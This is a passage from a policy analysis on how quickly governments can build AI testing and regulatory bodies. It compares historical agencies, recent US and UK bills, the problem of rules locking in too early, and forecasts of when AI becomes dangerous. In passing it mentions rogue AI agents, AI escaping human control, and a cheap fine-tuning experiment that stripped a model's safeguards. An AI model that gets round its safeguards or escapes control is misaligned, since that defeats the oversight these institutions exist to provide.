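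More money also brings competition for staff. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that, alongside the new funding for AISI, the British Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents. There will also be a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. All three will want some of the same specialists, and the new bodies will find people with the right experience most easily at AISI.

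The EU AI Office is probably the most durable of the four because the AI Act gives it duties that a commissioner cannot cancel alone. Changing the Act requires the European Parliament and the member states to agree on a new law, as they did to postpone the rules for high-risk systems.

### The United Nations and an "IAEA for AI"

In November 2024 the national bodies launched a network of AI safety institutes, whose members compare their methods by testing the same models. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It can help governments interpret one another's results, but it cannot send inspectors.

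The United Nations has built two bodies of its own, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. An advisory group proposed both in September 2024, and governments accepted the idea in principle that month. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 members were appointed in February 2026, 17 months after the proposal.

The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, 22 months after the proposal. That is fast for the UN, largely because the task is easy. The panel summarises research and the Dialogue lets governments discuss it, so no country has to admit inspectors or disclose secrets.

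In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for an international framework on AI within a year. His term ends in December, so his successor would have to get countries to agree to it. Britain may try something similar through the G20, the group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027. The parliamentary committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could use the chair to secure a global convention on AI safety.

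In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect and audit them. The next month Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. A government might accept limits on its own companies if such an agency could assure it that rivals were observing the same limits. National testing bodies cannot provide that assurance, because few governments would rely on a rival's report about its own companies.

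The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest on what inspectors would count. Stolen plutonium is missing from the inventory, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. AI also has no accepted equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. A threshold based on the computing power used for training would be measurable, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less of it.

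Inspectors could count specialised chips instead. A few companies make the most advanced ones, and big data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. But inspectors who knew where the chips were still wouldn't know what they were being used for, and companies would resist letting foreign inspectors look at their code. West Germany and Japan had similar fears about foreign inspectors, which led to the narrow access rules under which the IAEA later missed Iraq's weapons programme.

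Research into verifying what an AI system or data centre is doing could narrow this gap. Narayan suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop such methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Governments can fund this work now, whether or not they agree to create an agency. If they do create one, states would still have to decide how much access to allow it, and the IAEA's history suggests that this would take longer than developing the methods.

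### The five dates

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a reasonable trigger for all four AI bodies. The table gives the time from mandate to first operation, and counts AISI from the announcement of the taskforce:

| Institution | First operation | Time since mandate | Right to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectorate | Inspection in Utah | 33 days | Yes |
| US aviation inspection | Airworthiness inspection | Under 7 months | Yes |
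| US drug review | First drugs cleared for safety | Under 7 months | Yes |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Evaluation guides, not tests | 7 months | No |
| US AI centre | Test of an unreleased model | Under 12 months | No |
| UK AISI | Test of an unreleased model | About 14 months | No |
| US reactor licensing | Construction permit | About 2 years | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Start of its enforcement powers | 30 months | Yes |
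| IAEA | Inspection in Norway | 4½ years | Only with the state's agreement |
| Chemical Safety Board | Start of operations | Over 7 years | Yes |

If AISI's job is to test the models that companies offer it, it reached working scale around the end of 2025. The American centre's 40 evaluations suggest that it did so by May 2026, though this is a generous judgement because so few of its reports are public. Neither body has reached working scale as a check on every important model, because companies can still decline to have a model tested. Neither has yet had a first correction, in which a government reforms the body in response to an exposed failure.

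The table makes the two testing bodies' speed look more impressive than it was, because they started without a regulator's power to block a product. The first aviation inspector to examine an aircraft, in December 1926, was applying a law that could keep unsafe aircraft out of commercial service. The drug reviewers of 1938 could block a medicine, so they needed legal procedures and defensible evidence from the start. When AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic could have released the model whatever the result. A testing body can put off developing such procedures and standards of evidence until it has the power to block a release.

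The speed of AISI and the American centre is good evidence of how fast a government can recruit experts and run tests when it has money and companies are willing to take part, but weak evidence of how fast it could build an AI regulator. The EU AI Office is a better guide to that, and it had to wait 30 months for its enforcement powers to begin.

According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the parliamentary committee wants a regulator separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks, pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. AISI would supply the technical evidence. The government has been more cautious. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers, as reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister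 promises greater safeguards*.

In his October speech, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Earlier factory laws had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. Four inspectors were far too few for thousands of mills, but they had a right to enter them, whereas AISI has more than a hundred experts but needs an invitation.

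## Using an existing agency or creating a new one

A government that wants AI testers to have legal powers can either give the job to an existing agency or create a new one.

An existing agency has offices, can pay people and sign contracts, and can go to court in its own name. A new body can take more than a year to reach this point, as most of the Carter-era agencies did. An established regulator may also have the power to fine companies and demand documents, and lawyers who know how to use that power.

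An existing agency may know nothing about the new subject, and its managers may care more about their older work. Its older mission can also conflict with the new one, as promoting reactors conflicted with regulating them at the Atomic Energy Commission.

An existing agency may give a new task low priority, as the Federal Reserve did. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban abusive mortgage practices, but it did not use this power broadly until July 2008, after the housing bubble had burst. It had the economists, lawyers and bank examiners to act sooner, but protecting borrowers was a minor part of its job.

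### Four cases

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies with about 170,000 staff into the Department of Homeland Security. President George W. Bush signed the law in November 2002, and most of the agencies moved in on 1 March 2003. They could keep working because they brought their people and powers with them. Getting them to work as one department took far longer. The Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes in January 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list in 2025. The department first got a clean audit of all its accounts in fiscal 2013.

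In response to the financial crisis, Congress passed a law in July 2010 that moved consumer protection from the Federal Reserve and six other agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, due to open a year later. Some staff transferred from the existing agencies, and the Federal Reserve funded the Bureau, so it did not have to wait for Congress to approve a budget. It opened on time and had about 1,000 staff by late 2012. However, it opened without a confirmed director, and until it had one it could not supervise payday lenders and other companies that were not banks. President Barack Obama filled the post in January 2012, using a disputed procedure.

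*Online safety.* The British government named Ofcom as its preferred online safety regulator in February 2020, more than three and a half years before the Online Safety Act became law. Around the time the Act passed, about 350 people at Ofcom were working on online safety, some of them hired from large technology companies. Ofcom had also been regulating some video-sharing platforms under an older law, so its staff had cases to learn from. It published its first draft codes of practice two weeks after the Act passed.

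*Digital markets.* Britain's Digital Markets Unit opened in April 2021 inside the Competition and Markets Authority. It was supposed to regulate the largest technology companies, but Parliament did not pass the necessary law until May 2024. In the meantime its staff, a few dozen people at first, studied markets such as mobile phones using the Authority's existing powers. The Authority opened its first investigation under the new law, into Google's search business, two weeks after the law took effect.

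| Body | Law | New powers or duties begin | Time from law | Preparation before the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | March 2003 | Over 3 months | Little |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | 12 months | Little |
| Ofcom, online safety | October 2023 | March 2025 | Almost 17 months | From 2020 |
| Digital Markets Unit | May 2024 | January 2025 | About 7 months | From April 2021 |

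Ofcom took longer than the new Bureau, even though it was an established regulator that had prepared for years. Ofcom had to write codes and consult the public on them, while the Bureau inherited rules that banks already followed. AI regulators would be in Ofcom's position, because there are few binding rules for them to inherit. Ofcom's preparation still helped, since it would otherwise have started hiring and drafting only when the Act passed.

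The Digital Markets Unit started work almost 45 months before it got the powers it needed, and the companies had no new duties in that time.

Creating a separate agency does not guarantee that its work will remain a priority. In February 2025 the acting director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered its staff to stop nearly all work, although the law creating the agency was still in force.

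### What federal agencies did with earlier AI duties

Existing agencies have sometimes failed to carry out modest instructions on AI. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 requirements in two executive orders and a 2020 law, most of them about how the government should promote and use AI. They searched public documents in October and November 2022 and could verify that agencies had implemented fewer than 40% of the requirements. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had not done so.

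Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true figure could be higher. But many of the requirements were about transparency, such as publishing an inventory, and unpublished work does not meet those. Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague instructions as well as a lack of expertise, staff and committed leaders. In 2020, less than 2% of new American PhDs in machine learning went into government.

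Agencies' record improved later. Congress wrote the duty to publish AI inventories into law, and in 2023 President Joe Biden told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. By December 2024 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. This past record does not measure what agencies can do now, and listing their own software is much easier than inspecting another organization's most advanced model. But it suggests that an agency is more likely to act when it has a clear instruction and a named person in charge.

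### Three places to put AI oversight

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. The most ambitious current licensing proposal is Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for a new National AI Charter Authority, modelled on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund the authority and that its inspectors could order a company to shut down a system. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the idea, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business.

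The dedicated agency in Jayapal's proposal would have no older mission to protect, and fees would give it some independence from yearly budgets. But it would need to go through every stage of building an institution. Congress would also have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, with renewals every ten years, which could make the largest companies' licences depend on party politics. The proposal is still a framework without bill text, and it does not define an AI company.

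A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give an existing department, the Department of Energy, the job of testing the most advanced AI models, and developers could not release those models without taking part. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets. It would have to start testing within 90 days and propose a plan for permanent oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That deadline is plausible for a first exercise by existing laboratory staff, but not for a full inspectorate. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

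Other existing regulators could cover AI in their own fields. FDA staff understand medicine and FAA staff understand aircraft, subjects that would take an AI specialist years to learn. This approach works well for an AI system that reads X-rays, but less well for a general-purpose model that can help with both medicine and hacking, because no sector regulator is responsible for the whole model.

Several members of Congress want to strengthen the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte wants it to lead the development of AI standards for different sectors. The bipartisan Senate bill covered in the article would give the centre a basis in law and make it easier for the government to hire AI experts. Senator Maria Cantwell, one of the bill's sponsors, went further in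 October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan for standards from NIST, the centre's parent agency, with continuous testing and independent audits before release.

This option would save more technical work than any other, because the centre already has evaluators, software and relationships with companies, but it has no experience of compelling anyone. The Commerce Department also exists largely to promote American business, so Congress would repeat the arrangement it chose for aviation in 1926. The centre is probably still the best place to start, provided that its findings and its power to act do not depend on what a Commerce Secretary wants for the industry.

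### The bills of late 2026

Most of the leading bills in Congress would house AI regulation in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up a new regulator there and let the government block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would use the Department of Homeland Security instead.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Body | What it would do |
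|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | New regulator in Commerce | Government staff test models inside companies against federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | New regulator in Commerce | Models need approval before release; independent organisations check them |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | New regulator in Commerce | Independent organisations review companies; no binding federal safety standards |
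| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | DHS | Companies keep the ability to shut systems down, and DHS can order them to use it |

SAFE is the only one of the three Commerce bills with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented it as a minimum that states could exceed, with civil penalties for violations. The draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would let the testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. To use such a power, the centre would need a defensible way to measure capability growth, and the disputes over METR's figures show how hard that is.

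The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Its July version created an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could suspend development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, who wrote the original with her, has not endorsed the changes.

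The AI Kill Switch Act has the shortest deadline. It would give DHS 90 days after enactment to issue rules and require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

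A rule requiring a working off switch is fairly narrow, so DHS may be able to finish it in 90 days, though agencies often miss such deadlines. Deciding when to use the switch would be harder for DHS. Its cybersecurity agency is the obvious choice for the work, but that agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. DHS would have to consult the Commerce Department before giving an order, and would probably rely on the testing centre's evaluators.

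### Who would do the testing

SAFE would use government testers, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on outside organisations. Anthropic's draft bill would also use outside evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge.

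Very few organisations can test AI systems today, so using outside testers may not be a quick way around slow government hiring. The regulator would also need its own experts to write licensing criteria and check the testers' work, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading AI developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent.

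The White House may create some demand for assessors before any law passes. Its Super Intelligence Force has told the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. This gives auditors practice, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

### Money on a separate track

The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft might have gone to eight House committees as a single bill, so its sponsors split it up. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill establishing the centre in law went to the Science Committee.

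The Science Committee unanimously approved the centre's bill in June, but the bill authorises only $20 million a year. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress also has to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorisation only permits spending.

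Congress could therefore give a regulator strong powers but not the staff to use them. It did much the same to the Chemical Safety Board. Funding the centre first would be safer, because it could then hire and train people while Congress debated its powers, as Ofcom did while Parliament debated its own.

SAFE might need roughly $50 million a year before any spending on computing. This assumes that the government places 15 evaluators at each of five companies and employs another 50 people to write standards, investigate incidents and handle legal cases, and that each of these 125 people costs $400,000 a year, the figure used earlier. The total is five times the centre's present appropriation and two and a half times the amount the Science Committee approved.

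### Whether 18 months is too long

Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. Hashim and colleagues call the delay "a very, very long wait" and consider it the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed SAFE in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. At the rate METR estimated in January 2026, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 18-fold in that time.

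For the body that has to do the work, 18 months is short. The hypothetical testing body from the first section needed 39 months after its law passed to reach working scale. SAFE's regulator could move faster by using the existing centre's leaders and staff. Suppose money is available on the first day and the centre's current staff start on the methods at once:

| New recruits | Recruitment ends | Training ends | Methods ready | Testing can start |
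|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need 12 months' training | Month 9 | Month 21 | Month 15 | Month 21 |
| Experienced, need 3 months' training | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 15 |

The regulator would start testing three months before the deadline if it hired experienced people, and three months after it if it hired beginners. A delay in funding would push back either schedule. The regulator would reach working scale about six months after testing starts.

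The deadline for safety standards seems the least realistic part of this schedule. Fifteen months is longer than the drafters of the EU's code of practice needed, but much shorter than the 41 months it took to get the first European AI standard cited. SAFE's standards would be binding, so companies could challenge them in court and the regulator would have to justify each one. An early set of narrow standards, for example on dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, seems more achievable than a complete set.

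The emergency powers have the opposite problem, since the Secretary could halt a model before the new evaluators arrive. This is defensible in an obvious emergency, such as a model already attacking other companies' computers. Judging a less obvious danger would take expertise, and the Secretary would have to rely on the existing centre for it. The Secretary would also need to be seen as impartial. In November, House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports.

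A single 18-month delay for every duty makes little sense, because some duties need little preparation. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, because the regulator needs only a secure system and a few analysts to receive the reports. The centre already tests models by agreement, so a legal right of access could begin on the day the law passes. Congress could keep the 18 months for the binding standards and for stationing evaluators inside companies.

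None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The 18 months would begin only after he changed his mind or Congress overrode him. Before then, Congress could still give the testing centre more money through an ordinary spending bill.

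## Choosing when to start, given uncertain arrival and the risk of a wrong mandate

Congress could pay for more AI testers now, or wait until it has a better idea of what they should test. A body designed for the wrong danger wastes money and can be hard to change. But if Congress waits, a body that takes years to build may open after the harm has happened.

### The argument for starting early

The argument has five premises, and people who would rather wait can object to each of them.

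*AI could cause severe harm before a government can build an institution to prevent it.* Nobody knows when AI will become that dangerous, or whether it will, and forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades. Incidents such as the Hugging Face breach have already done some harm, but governments may not need a new inspectorate to deal with them.

*Building an institution takes years, even with plenty of money.* AISI and the UN inspectors in Iraq started much faster, but both relied on people already trained elsewhere, and neither had to wait for a legislature. This premise is therefore fairly weak for voluntary testing and much stronger for a regulator with binding powers.

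*A finished institution would reduce the harm.* This is probably the hardest premise to support. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly and still missed its secret weapons programme. AI inspectors could miss dangers too, and their approval might make everyone else less careful. AISI has helped companies fix weaknesses in their safeguards, but that is only modest evidence that a testing body could prevent a disaster.

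*Some work done early stays useful.* Experienced staff, secure computers and a legal right to examine models should keep their value for longer than a test written for this year's models, which may reveal little about those released three years later. That value will be lost if politicians close the body, as Congress did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

Whether starting late is worse than starting early depends on the kind of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how regulation usually lags behind a technology and then catches up. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. According to the article, this pattern only counts as a success if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Waiting for more evidence about AI is therefore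 reasonable for someone who expects harm to build up gradually, like air pollution, but not for someone who expects a sudden and permanent catastrophe.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The main drawback of starting early is *mandate lock-in*, in which an institution's first tasks, thresholds or methods persist after the technology has outgrown them. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem with controlling technologies themselves. A technology is easy to control at first, he wrote, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car, whose design was easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

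A government that regulates AI faces this dilemma twice, because the regulator can become as hard to change as the technology. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, warned that early AI institutions would constrain later policy, since governments facing an unexpected change often use whatever institutions and legal texts they already have. Three things preserve the early choices:

- *Statutes.* Changing a law requires a new majority and time on the legislature's agenda. Congress took 24 years to add a test of effectiveness to the drug law of 1938.
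- *Staff skills.* An agency hires and trains people for its existing work. They know its methods well and may have little time to learn others.
- *Beneficiaries.* Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may prefer it to a better one, especially if new competitors find it harder to meet.

Collingridge recommended making choices that are easy to reverse, rather than waiting. He used the term *control cost* for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, which lose less money if they prove wrong. He was also wary of projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure. By these standards, a team of 50 evaluators is a safer early choice than a licensing system that took five years to negotiate.

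*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Regulators have done well when a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, because even a disruptive innovation is made of the same chemical elements as older ones. They have also done well with aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of competent organisations can build precautions into their equipment and routines. They have struggled more with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and hard to define. General-purpose AI seems to belong to this last group, although it is easier to supervise than most such technologies because it has few leading developers.

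### Three rules that the technology outgrew

**American reactor rules.** The Atomic Energy Commission issued its main licensing regulation, Part 50, in 1956. When NRC (2026) announced an alternative, it described Part 50 as "built around" light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for those designs.

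The NRC had known about the problem for decades. Until the mid-1980s it had almost no explicit policy for advanced reactors and decided case by case how far each one had to meet the light-water criteria, according to its staff. In *Regulation of Advanced Nuclear Power Plants; Statement of Policy* (1986), the NRC promised to make licensing these reactors less complex and uncertain. The commissioners updated this policy in 1994 and 2008 but left Part 50 in place.

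The NRC's *Approaches to Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2006) proposed a new Part 53 that would work for any type of reactor, and asked whether it was too early to start on rules for types other than light-water reactors. Ten companies and organisations, including the reactor makers General Electric, Westinghouse and Areva, sent comments. According to Reyes's *Staff Recommendations Regarding a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Revision* (2007), the ten supported the idea but did not want the NRC to start writing the rule yet. Most of them wanted the agency to concentrate on the light-water reactors it was about to license.

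Reyes, the NRC's senior staff official, recommended postponing the work until the agency had a real design to test it on. He had budgeted just over one full-time employee for it the following year, and planned to reassign even that. The delay made some sense, since rules for reactors that nobody has applied to build may turn out to be wrong. But without suitable rules, companies had less reason to apply.

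The NRC's expertise was still concentrated in light-water reactors. In 2012 it told Congress that its research base for other reactor types was "much more limited", and "almost nonexistent" for some of the more distant designs. A 2019 law ordered the agency to write the new rule, Part 53, by the end of 2027. The NRC published a proposal in October 2024, and the rule took effect on 29 April 2026. *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by Hogan Lovells, notes that Part 53 is optional, so Part 50 is still available.

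The old rules, written around light-water reactors, made licensing other designs slower and more expensive, but not impossible. In December 2023 the NRC used them to approve construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt. Starting regulation later might not have prevented the lock-in, because much of the rules' detail was added only as light-water reactors took over the market. An agency founded in 1965 would probably have written much the same rules.

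The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. When it opened for signature in January 1993, the lists did not include the Novichok nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed, although the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had publicly revealed the programme the year before. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The Convention's members agreed to add these agents in November 2019. This was the first change to the lists, and it took effect in June 2020.

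The Convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, so using Novichok was always illegal and the gap was less serious than it looks. Listing these agents brought them under the rules for declaration and routine inspection. Governments may also have hesitated to list them earlier because a list describes their chemical structure.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. This approach worked badly for a model that can write a job advertisement, a computer program or a phishing email. In September 2021, Stix wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to forecast which rules AI would need. ChatGPT appeared 14 months later, and legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models before they finished the Act.

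The final law, which took effect in August 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of such models have stricter duties.

The new threshold may already be causing its own lock-in. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that people can run smaller models below the threshold on ordinary computers and modify them freely. It cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a commercial model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Measuring the computing used to train the original model does not detect such a change. The threshold still helps find the companies that train the largest models, because large training runs are hard to hide.

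| Rule | Time from the original text to the correction taking effect | Event that made the problem clear | Time from that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor rules | 70 years | The 1986 policy on advanced reactors | Almost 40 years |
| Chemical weapons lists | 27 years | The Salisbury attack | 27 months |
| EU AI Act | Over 3 years | The release of ChatGPT | 20 months |

The EU was quick because the Act was still a draft, which legislators could change without repealing anything. The chemical weapons lists changed fairly fast once an attack had made the omission embarrassing. The reactor rules were already in force, no similar embarrassment prompted a change, and established companies wanted the NRC to work on their applications first. Three cases are too few to show how long corrections usually take, but they suggest that governments should worry most about rules that work well enough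 for existing companies.

### The odds of being ready

A government can compare the risk of lock-in with the risk of being late. Suppose that it expects a dangerous AI capability to arrive at one of four times, with these invented odds:

- 20% in 2 years
- 20% in 4 years
- 30% in 7 years
- 30% in 12 years

An institution that takes five years to build will be ready in year 5 if work starts now. It will be in time if the capability arrives in year 7 or 12, which has a 60% probability. If work starts in three years, the institution will be ready in year 8 and in time only for an arrival in year 12.

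| Lead time | In time if it starts now | In time if it starts in three years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 3 years | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Now suppose that starting early adds a 50% chance of choosing the wrong design. Starting now is better if:

added chance of a wrong design × cost of repairing it < gain in readiness × harm of being unready

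With a five-year lead time, starting now is better if half the cost of repairing a wrong mandate is less than 30% of the harm of being unready, so the repair can cost up to 60% of that harm. With a three-year lead time, the limit falls to 40%, because waiting does less harm when the institution can be built faster.

Repairing a wrong design usually costs little. Even $100 million a year for a testing centre is small compared with a disaster that costs billions. Delay matters more, because a badly designed institution may still be unready when the danger arrives. In the worst case, nobody repairs a wrong design in time, and an early start with a five-year lead time has only a 60% × 50%, or 30%, chance of producing a working institution in time, the same as waiting. If the government repairs half of the wrong designs in time, the chance rises to 45%.

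These calculations assume that a body started three years later would have the right design. A government might learn less from waiting than it hopes, particularly if it has no staff examining the technology in the meantime. An early body also learns from its own mistakes and may be useful before it is fully built.

The model leaves out some reasons to wait. Politicians might close an early body before it is needed, and its existence could give people false confidence. The model also assumes that AI becomes dangerous on a single date, but AI's hacking skills may become dangerous years before an AI system could escape human control. A body could therefore be ready too late for the first danger but in time for the second.

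### Two forecasts from 2026

Published forecasts vary far more than the invented odds suggest. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. Their median estimates were an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median arrival date of 2050. Together these imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. An AI counted as AGI only if it could outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

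Neither forecast gives odds for every year, so the table relies on assumptions to fill the gaps. Clark's figures imply a 43% chance of arrival in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, and the table assumes that this chance stays the same in each later year. It spreads the experts' 40% evenly over 2027 to 2050. The table also assumes that the institution takes five years to build, and "now" means January 2027.

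| Forecast | In time if it starts now | In time if it starts in three years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 7% | 1% | 6 points |
| Expert panel | 92% | 87% | 5 points |

Starting now would gain little under either forecast, because a five-year project would probably be too late whenever it starts if Clark is right, and early enough even after a delay if the experts are. With the same 50% risk of a wrong design, starting now is worthwhile only if the burden of repairing that design is less than about a tenth of the harm of being unready. That could still be true if the harm were catastrophic.

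Starting now makes the most difference if the danger is likely to arrive between January 2032, when a body started now would open, and January 2035, when one started three years later would open. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. On that forecast, a body started now has a better than even chance of opening in time, but one started in three years does not.

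On Clark's forecast, building the body faster would help far more than starting a five-year project earlier. A body that took two years to build would be ready in January 2029 and have a 40% chance of being in time. Building one that quickly would mean expanding an existing testing centre and giving it a narrow job, such as checking for dangerous hacking and biological capabilities.

Both forecasts deserve some scepticism. Clark's company sells AI, and a system that builds its successor might not cause harm immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The forecasts also concern different events, so Clark and the experts may disagree less than the dates suggest. A government that cannot tell which forecast is more accurate should start with work that would be useful under both.

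### Building in stages

Staged building means making the choices that are easy to reverse first and postponing those that are hard to reverse:

1. *Staff and measurement.* The government expands a small testing team, buys secure computing and collects reports of incidents. If the danger turns out to be different, the team can change its tests without a new law.
2. *Legal access.* A law gives the team the right to examine models. Broad wording helps here, because a right to examine "chatbots" would soon be too narrow.
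3. *Temporary thresholds.* The regulator uses early results to decide which companies have extra duties, and sets a date for revising the threshold.
4. *Binding tests and approval.* Companies need to pass set tests before release. This stage is the hardest to reverse and needs the most reliable methods.

Researchers do not yet agree on how much training computation should bring a model under regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements that would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training calculations, a 10,000-fold range. With so little agreement, a threshold fixed in a treaty would very likely be wrong.

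Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below the EU's threshold.

Legislatures can deal with this through *delegated updating*, in which an agency can change a computing threshold without a new law. Scholefield and colleagues found such a power in the EU AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 1047 bill. One proposed treaty would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

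A power to update a rule is useful only if the rule is enacted and stays in force. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Delegation also makes a rule easier to weaken, since an agency under pressure could raise the threshold until the rule covers almost nobody. A legislature can limit this by capping the threshold and requiring the agency to publish its reasons. It can also follow the Chemical Weapons Convention and put the broad prohibition in the main text and the details in a list that is easier to change.

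Staging has its own risks. Politicians may complete the first stage and then lose interest, as happened for years with Britain's Digital Markets Unit. The first staff can also lock in the body's focus. A team of hacking specialists will write tests for hacking, and may be slow to notice a danger that takes psychologists or biologists to recognise.

### Whether planned reviews happen

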